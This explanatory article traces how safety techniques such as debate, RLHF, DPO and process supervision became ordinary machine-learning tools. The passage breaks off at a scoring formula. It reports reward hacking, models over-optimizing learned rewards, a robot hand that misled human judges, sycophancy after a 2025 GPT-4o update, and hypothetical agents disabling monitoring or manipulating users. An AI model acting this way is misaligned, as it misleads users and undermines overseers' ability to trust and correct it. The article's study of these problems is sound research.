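# Loss of Safety Motivation When Alignment Techniques Become Standard Machine Learning

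## What it means for a technique to lose its safety motivation

Several techniques that researchers developed or adopted to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe are now ordinary tools for making it more accurate or useful. One example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their proposal, two systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge. Later researchers had copies of a language model, a program that produces text, argue with one another because this raised the model's scores on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. They kept the arguing but left out the weaker judge whom the 2018 proposal was meant to help.

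A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples to raise a score the designers have chosen, and the formula for that score is called the objective function. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. In reinforcement learning, the model, called an agent, takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more frequent. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

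Alignment originally meant making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The word now often means fine-tuning a language model on instructions and on people's preferences between its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an attempt to align models with human values. RLHF trains a model to score highly on a learned prediction of what people prefer. Someone who hears that a company has aligned its model therefore cannot tell whether the company worked on the original problem.

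Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward hacking was long a theoretical curiosity but now brings new and systemic risks in large models.

### Safety worries as machine-learning problems

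In the mid-2010s, much of the public discussion of AI accidents focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation, as critics had already complained. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and they expected research on these problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

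There was probably an institutional reason too. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety still had no independent conference, and its researchers met in workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, which are large general AI conferences. Experimental results help researchers get a hearing at such conferences.

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of a real system. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

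| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Where the design goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster | The objective covers the task and ignores the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, when the reward is for seeing no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it cannot keep asking people what they have lost | The right objective costs too much to evaluate often |
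| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | The objective is right, but trial and error does damage |
| Distributional shift | Carry habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The objective is right, but the training data differ from the conditions of use |

This phrasing gave each problem a first experiment and a connection to existing literature. For scalable oversight, the suggested first experiment used a simple control task such as balancing a pole. The experimenter shows the agent its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes and checks whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. The suggested next steps were Atari games, and then tasks in which a person supplies the few rewards directly.

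The same example shows how easily a technique can lose its safety motivation. Amodei and colleagues remarked that a good method of this sort would be "useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety". Their safety argument concerned what the agent learns about signals that are easy to obtain, such as a user's glance at a room. Hiding a mess under the rug pleases a user who only glances, but the glance then no longer predicts the user's detailed verdict, so an agent that occasionally receives that verdict should learn not to hide messes. They proposed a version of the Atari test in which the agent can alter the score on the screen without altering the real score. Without that feature, the experiment measures how few rewards an agent needs to play well, which any reinforcement learning laboratory would like to know for reasons of cost alone.

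The 2016 example also leaves out the case where a system knows more than its judge. The true objective in that example is how happy a user would be after looking at the result in detail for a few hours. A person with enough time could give the right verdict, but that time is expensive. When the system knows more than the person, extra time may not help. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses "scalable oversight" for this harder case, the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The 2016 paper does note that an agent whose reward comes from a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that human, and that a sufficiently capable agent might see through traps set to catch it cheating. But it mentions these risks only in passing, and a reader could take up the suggested experiments without considering them.

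*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues instead that the five problems were too far removed from systems already in use. The short workshop paper cites nothing later than 2020, so it was probably written some years before it was posted. It compares three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to supervise operators by reviewing what they did, but rarely used it. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's inadequate safety culture as the cause. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car, but he had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to act.

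Raji and Dobbe's other cases concern harms that the word "accident" excludes and the use of substitute data. Netflix improved its recommendations through a public contest that exposed subscribers' private records, and dropped its plan for a second contest after a lawsuit. An accident is by definition a departure from the designer's intention, but this harm came from what Netflix intended to do. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool relied on guidelines and journal articles. After a new drug was approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, lung cancer guidelines changed, but Watson's predictions stayed the same. Raji and Dobbe classify this as a scalable oversight problem, but the category fits loosely because the tool lacked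 data more than it lacked evaluation.

A few selected cases cannot show how common such failures are. The Uber case still poses a problem for a purely technical view of safety, because the mechanism existed and people did not use it. Dobbe (2025) returned to this theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, which is an expert review of AI risks.

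### Does motive matter?

If a safety mechanism can fail because nobody cares to use it, motive seems to matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a view that defines the field by motive. On this view, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They defend it against two narrower views, one that limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems and one that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that the Safety Conception explains why the field includes both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power and technical work on detecting anomalous inputs, which have little in common except the aim of reducing harm. They also argue that a field that understood itself this way would choose its projects and experts by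 how much harm they are likely to prevent.

On this account, the people who proposed debate for weak judges were doing safety research, and the people who used it to raise test scores were not, even if their experiments had been identical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar case. They observe that two papers could report similar experiments while only one framed its contribution in terms of future systems, and they hold that this framing is independent of what the experiments contribute. They use the point against gatekeepers who would admit only research with the approved framing. It also counts somewhat against their own definition, because two researchers could run identical experiments with only one of them aiming to reduce harm. They could answer that the definition is meant to guide decisions about whom to fund and consult, not to grade results.

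The opposing view is that a method that makes systems safer does so regardless of its user's motives. For example, a vendor might sell hospitals a program that passes unfamiliar scans to a doctor, having added that feature only to win the contract. The feature would protect patients just as well as if the vendor had added it for their safety. Good intentions also don't guarantee safety. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, contains an argument that safety measures are dangerous under certain assumptions, just as equipment that helps a doomed rock climber get higher makes the inevitable fall longer. The paper treats this argument as a challenge to the field's assumptions and examines several replies.

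The opposing view looks right when judging a finished system, though whether adoption has done more good than harm overall is a separate dispute. Motive matters earlier because it determines when people stop working. A team that wants a higher score can stop once the score rises, but a team that wants to know whether a person can catch a more capable system's mistakes has to keep going, because a higher score doesn't show this.

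### Methods that travel without their theory

Sociologists of science have studied how methods spread among people with different purposes. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) followed the rise of one approach to cancer in the United States. The approach combined the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, or "oncogenes", with laboratory methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987.

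Fujimura attributes the speed to the packaging. Skilled craft had become explicit routine through simplification and "the deletion of the contexts in which the technologies were developed". Laboratories could order enzymes by post and follow recipes from a manual. The biologist Walter Gilbert gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced DNA, and the student worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months. Such methods made problems "doable", meaning that a laboratory could finish them with the money, skills and time it had. Researchers used the theory to decide which gene to manipulate and for what purpose, and to interpret the outcome.

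In her account, many newcomers by 1984 were joining because everyone else was. They had careers to build, and they chose oncogene problems whether or not the work would yield a cure.

Fujimura does not discuss methods that spread without a theory, and she leaves it as an empirical question whether packages of theory and method matter as much in other bandwagons. Extending her account to machine learning is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one. A method should spread at least as easily without its theory, since newcomers have less to learn and no theory to accept. But they won't know what the method was for, so they will take their purpose and standard of success from their own field, which in machine learning usually means a benchmark. The cancer case gives little ground for optimism, because a cure became one consideration among many even though the theory spread with the method and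 sponsors wanted progress against the disease.

### Four checks

One can find out whether a technique has lost its safety motivation by asking its adopters four questions. Adopters here are the researchers and companies that use the technique but took no part in the safety programme it came from.

1. What do they say they are trying to do? This is the easiest thing to look up and the least reliable. An author can add a sentence about safety for a funder or cut one for a reviewer, and the word "alignment" now proves little.
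2. How do they measure success? If benchmark accuracy is the only number they report, a change that raises accuracy and makes the system harder to supervise will count as progress.
3. Does the part that carried the safety argument survive? In debate that part is a judge who knows less than the debaters. In the Atari experiment it is the on-screen score that the agent can falsify.
4. Does anyone still work on the open problem? Here the adopters' own papers are not enough, because a small group of safety researchers may carry on with a question that a much larger number of users ignore.

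People's motives for using a technique don't always predict whether they will preserve its safety-relevant part. A company with purely commercial aims may keep that part intact because its product would fail without it, while a well-intentioned researcher may test only accuracy.

Adopters may also never have had a safety motivation to lose, since several of these techniques have roots outside alignment, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and cited robotics research from 2014 that had already used direct human feedback as a reward. For distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data, they pointed to tools that econometricians had been building since 1949. A researcher who uses such a method for accuracy, such as a statistician correcting a model for shifted data, may be using it for its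 original purpose or may have arrived at it independently.

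## Learning from human preferences: from overseeing stronger systems to improving chatbots

Preference learning trains a system without a written definition of its goal. People compare examples of what the system does, and it learns from their choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the version that later chatbot training builds on. They were addressing the problem that people often cannot express what they want from a machine as a formula. For example, a programmer who wants a robot to scramble an egg would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition may satisfy it but still ruin the egg.

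Christiano and colleagues connected this difficulty with concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values. They wrote that a way to communicate people's actual objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. They also expected it to extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks, so the work had both safety and practical motives from the start.

The basic idea was older than either. Riad Akrour and colleagues had published much the same approach in 2012 and 2014, for small problems with features the researchers chose by hand. The 2017 team made the method efficient enough for large neural networks. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea's roots to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

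### Backflips and Atari games

In the 2017 method, the agent plays a game or moves a simulated robot while a person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, the person picks the better clip, declares a tie or declines to compare them. At the same time, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains to earn higher scores from the reward model.

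On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human choices beat agents trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, agents trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour and about $25 in computing.

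The team also taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. In less than an hour, a simulated robot learned from 900 comparisons to do backflips and land upright.

One variation failed in a way that matters for later methods. A program that knew the true reward stood in for a person and made all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true goal, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

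The experiments covered goals that people can recognize but cannot specify, such as a robot landing a backflip, and did not include work that people cannot judge.

### Helping the judge

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) sought an alignment method that would still work for agents with superhuman performance across many domains. Unaided people cannot reliably judge machine code, the state of a large corporate network, or the eventual effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

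Their proposal, recursive reward modeling, trains assistants for the human judge in stages. People first train an agent on a task they can evaluate themselves. That agent then helps them evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop to help a person judge the novel. Each assistant's job is easier than writing the novel, and people train them by the same method.

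The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the second assumption can fail, because checking a yes-or-no answer to a hard question can be as hard as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again once the user asks for an explanation, since explanations are easier to evaluate than to produce. This works only if people can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one. They also left open whether a small mistake by an early assistant would grow through the later stages. If errors stay bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, with each step depending on the one before.

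The safety argument also relied on two other features. The reward model is separate from the agent, so researchers can ask what the agent is aiming for without inferring it from the agent's behaviour. People also keep giving feedback, so they can catch the agent exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari result in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score the reward model gave the agent kept climbing while the real game score collapsed.

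They also had commercial use in mind, and wide adoption was part of their safety plan. They wrote that an aligned agent should cost no more to train and perform no worse than any other agent, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to build unaligned ones.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

RLHF for a language model usually begins with a starting model that has already learned from examples of good answers. The method then has three steps.

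1. **Collect comparisons.** The starting model writes two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.

2. **Fit a reward model.** The reward model gives each answer y a number r(y). A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

   P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions, because they depend only on differences between rewards.

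3. **Train the language model on the reward.** Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and q(y) the probability that the starting model gives it. Reinforcement learning then raises the average of

   r(y) − β log(p(y) / q(y))

   The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the number β sets its size.

The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers like the ones people compared, and its scores mean little for very different answers. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text during this training.

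### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied these steps to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with up to 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Leike and Christiano were among the co-authors, and the project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, so it was safety researchers, not outside adopters, who moved the method from robots to customer requests.

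About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from the model. They ranked four to nine at a time, which gave up to 36 comparisons per ranking. Labelers preferred the answers of one resulting model, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

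These were excellent results for a company. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and feedback improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Ouyang and colleagues also thought the low compute requirement was good for safety, since developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", the performance or resources given up to make a system safer. There was some tax at first, because scores on translation and reading comprehension fell, but mixing ordinary training text back in recovered most of the loss.

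The original question had narrowed, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that work on deployed models shows what succeeds and what fails, and that several proposals for superhuman systems use RLHF as a building block.

Their choice of measurements shows more exactly which parts of the safety motivation were lost. They wanted honest models, but judging honesty requires comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to find out, so they measured whether its statements were true. They also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, because this required too much speculation about how it would be used. Labelers prioritized helpfulness during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The models usually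 followed harmful instructions. When a prompt told them to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

The labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the models to the preferences of a particular group. People also disputed whether such commercial success, including ChatGPT's, made AI safer, and Christiano defended the work in 2023.

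### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run because it needs several large models in memory, generates new text throughout training, and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that reaches the same mathematical goal without reinforcement learning. The method depends on a short derivation.

For any fixed reward, the third step of RLHF has an exact solution:

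p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and shifts them towards answers with high rewards. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the equation also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

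r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so Z cancels:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(p(a)/q(a)) − β log(p(b)/q(b)))

This formula contains no separate reward, so one can train the language model directly on the comparisons. Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer a and halved that of b. With β equal to 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer a 80 percent of the time. With β equal to 0.1, it predicts only about 53 percent, so the model's probabilities have to change much more from their starting values to fit a strong preference.

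DPO keeps the comparisons and the starting model but removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, expressing rewards this way loses no generality, and one can still calculate the reward that a trained model implies.

The proof does not restore everything Leike and colleagues wanted. They hoped to examine the objective separately from the agent, but DPO puts both in a single network. This may be a modest loss, since a reward model is itself a neural network and hard to examine. The fixed set of comparisons is a bigger change, because the 2017 agent learned its endless Pong volleys under similar conditions. Rafailov and colleagues asked how over-optimization, meaning training so hard on a learned reward that real quality falls, would appear in DPO, and wondered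 whether a slight decline in one of their own experiments was an example.

The introduction to "Direct Preference Optimization" mentions systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable", but the advantages the paper claims for DPO are stability, performance and low computing requirements. The experiments used positive film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. On the summaries, DPO beat human-written references 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for standard RLHF. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged these comparisons, and a separate human study supported its judgments. The experiments are sensible tests of whether one training method can replace another, but they cannot show whether a model has learned to mislead its judge.

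### Fewer people and fewer parts

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a successor to DPO, simplified the method further by replacing comparisons, which are scarce and expensive, with labels that mark each answer as good or bad. Its formula borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses, in which losses weigh more than equal gains. KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and could do so with up to 90 percent fewer examples of good answers. Its stated attraction was that companies could collect such labels quickly and improve their models more often.

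*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) went further by removing the starting model from the formula, and with it the penalty for drift. DPO rewards a high probability relative to the starting model, whereas a language model writes its answers from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the model gave the preferred answer a higher average probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability of the words in an answer as its reward, and requires the preferred answer to win by a set margin. Meng and colleagues found that drift stayed low even without the penalty if the model learned slowly from varied data.

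A later textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), illustrates which advantages practitioners care about. It lists greater simplicity and a memory saving of 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. It also warns that a model without this anchor can collapse or drift more easily.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on three chat benchmarks, with versions of GPT-4 as the judge. It beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In some experiments a scoring program also chose the better and worse answers for training, so software supplied both the preferences and the evaluation. Their best model, with 9 billion parameters, scored 72.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 55. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote, the same model ranked 25th, while the model they started from ranked 36th. This was a real improvement, but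 much less striking than the automated result. They checked for one form of reward hacking, winning with longer answers, and reported little of it.

The same formulas soon spread beyond chatbots. Diffusion models make images by removing noise in many small steps, which makes the probability of a finished image hard to calculate. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO avoids this calculation by adding noise to a preferred image and a rejected one, then comparing how well the model and its starting version predict that noise. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to images. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) applies preference optimization to recommender systems, and *MDPO* (2025) applies it to mathematical reasoning.

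A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, so no human has to judge it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a first model, R1-Zero, it rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for this training partly because such models are open to reward hacking. A safety problem thus influenced an engineering decision, but the solution was to choose tasks with checkable answers, which people needed the least help judging. DeepSeek still used learned models of human preferences to train the finished R1 model on general requests.

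| Method | Source of feedback | Separate reward model | Limit on drift | New feedback during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari experiments, 2017 | People compare clips | Yes | None | Yes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | People rank answers | Yes | Explicit penalty | Some |
| DPO, 2023 | Comparisons | No | Starting model in the formula | No |
| KTO, 2024 | Good or bad labels | No | Starting model in the formula | No |
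| SimPO, 2024 | Comparisons, some by a scoring program | No | None in the formula | No |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | Automatic checks | No | Explicit penalty | Yes, from a program |

None of these methods includes the assistants that help a person judge, which were meant to make preference learning safe for stronger systems. Preference learning therefore does badly on the third of the four checks, whether the part that the safety argument depended on survives. This was almost inevitable, because recursive reward modeling was still a proposal in 2018 and adopters took up the part that already worked.

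### What "alignment" came to mean

Leike and colleagues defined a solution to the alignment problem as "a policy producing behavior that is in accordance with the user's intentions". They wanted to rule out failures such as an agent disabling its monitoring or preventing people from switching it off. As the methods spread, the definition shifted towards what the methods optimize.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generation, describes the goal of alignment as steering a model "toward outputs that humans prefer". In *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, preference alignment means "ensuring that outputs conform to human expectations". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as training a model "to satisfy human preferences". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, introduces DPO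 as "an alternative alignment method" that needs no reward model.

A system that persuades people to prefer a false answer is misaligned by the 2018 definition, because its users did not intend to be fooled, but it could count as a success by the 2025 definitions. That result is presumably unintended, and a chapter on a training formula may only need a working definition. Still, none of the 2025 definitions mentions deception or the limits of the person judging.

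Some of this literature still keeps part of the older concern. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* warns that a reward model is only a proxy for human preferences and that training can exploit its flaws, but it lists this with other practical drawbacks such as instability and cost. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* is mainly about such exploitation. Casper and colleagues discuss both oversight and deception, and ask researchers to examine the relation between "RLHF as an alignment strategy and RLHF as an engineering tool".

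### The problems that remained

The fourth check is whether researchers kept working on the original question, and they did. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimization. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a person and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's rose at first and then fell. More data and bigger reward models helped, but the basic pattern remained. Because a reward model stood in for the person, the study measured the gap between two models, not the further gap between what people approve of and what is good for them.

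Casper and colleagues address that further gap. They separate problems that better practice could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones, which need some other method. Careless or unrepresentative labelers are a solvable problem. Another arose with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged it from flat images, and it learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked to them like grasping. A second camera angle might have fixed that.

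The fundamental problems they list include people's inability to evaluate difficult work and how easily a system can mislead them. In one experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. This is much closer to the situation for which Leike and colleagues had proposed assistants. Comparisons can also fail when people choose reasonably each time. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 10, but people recognize B's value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think it worthless. Most comparisons will then favour A.

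One consequence of training on approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues noted that models show it even before RLHF, that RLHF had not eliminated it and sometimes made it worse, and that RLHF's exact contribution was unclear.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI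 had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The episode supports Ouyang and colleagues' argument for working on deployed systems, because real use exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But this was a fault users could see for themselves. They might not notice it in a confident, agreeable answer on a subject they do not understand, and could give that answer the same thumbs-up without complaining.

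## Rewarding the steps of reasoning: from human-approved thinking to higher test scores

Outcome supervision, like a thumbs-up, rewards only the final answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Process supervision rewards each step of the model's reasoning, so people can also approve or reject how it got to the answer.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made the safety case for rewarding the steps of reasoning. They worried about reward hacking by highly capable systems, and expected that such systems would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that raised the score more easily than doing the job.

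Stuhlmüller and Byun pointed out that people often trust things for reasons other than past results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules involved. The two researchers wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way. An outcome-based business adviser would learn from the profits that followed its decisions. A process-based one would imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help examine them.

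Their version of process supervision went beyond feedback on written steps. Designers would divide a long task into short ones that each made sense alone, and train a component for each from human demonstrations or feedback. To find out whether iron supplements help a particular person, for instance, one component might search for studies, another might check whether a study was a randomized trial, and another might combine the results. Keeping each component small would limit how much uninterpretable computation and hidden knowledge it could contain. The method would also be practical for tasks like thirty-year forecasts, because designers could train the system without waiting thirty years for the results.

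Stuhlmüller and Byun also predicted why developers might abandon the approach. Developers can almost always improve a system of separate components on any single measure by adjusting all the components together to raise the final score, but the components then lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. But Stuhlmüller and Byun thought impressive results from process-based feedback might change researchers' tastes.

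### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they described as the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language. The team included Irving, who had co-proposed debate. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check them. Their 70-billion-parameter language model wrote out its solutions step by step, a format known as a chain of thought.

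They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution has at least one wrong step. They reported the second rate separately for a safety reason, because a program can easily throw out solutions with wrong answers but misses wrong reasoning behind a right answer.

The most outcome-based method repeatedly trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the most process-based method trained it to imitate solutions written by people. The team also trained reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels, which annotators supplied by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560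 solutions.

| How the model trained | How it chose among its attempts | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

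Training on final answers and training on reasoning steps produced similar accuracy, but training on answers needed far less human labelling. Each question took one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) of labelling, compared with hundreds for a full solution. A company that cared only about accuracy could reasonably choose to train on answers. The two methods differed in the quality of the reasoning they produced. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total for two days.

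The trace figures are rough because annotators checked 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would fall to 7.9 percent if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and rise to 31.7 percent if one annotator was enough.

Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time and with its own training labels only 77 percent, even though it had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned against generalizing from this result, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. They therefore expected mathematics to understate the difference between supervising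 steps and supervising final answers.

Their main argument for process supervision concerned such cases. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction may learn to push them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant proposes it, the action gets no extra reward for changing the users later. The assistant might still change its users, but training would not reinforce it for doing so.

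A drawback of process supervision is that people have to understand the actions they judge. A computer can optimize a chip layout against measured power consumption and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues thought people would need help from methods such as debate for process supervision to be competitive in general.

They also warned that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent its reasoning, most of which may happen inside the network. This is a large departure from Ought's plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted many small components whose roles people understood, but here one large network wrote every step. The researchers, who had an explicit interest in safety, kept the feedback on steps but dropped the limit on hidden computation.

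### A negative alignment tax

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Schulman, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, much more human feedback and the harder problems of the MATH dataset. Paid labelers read solutions from a model built on GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

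The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Labels on these solutions were more useful because the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing examples in roughly this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the product of these probabilities:

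score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

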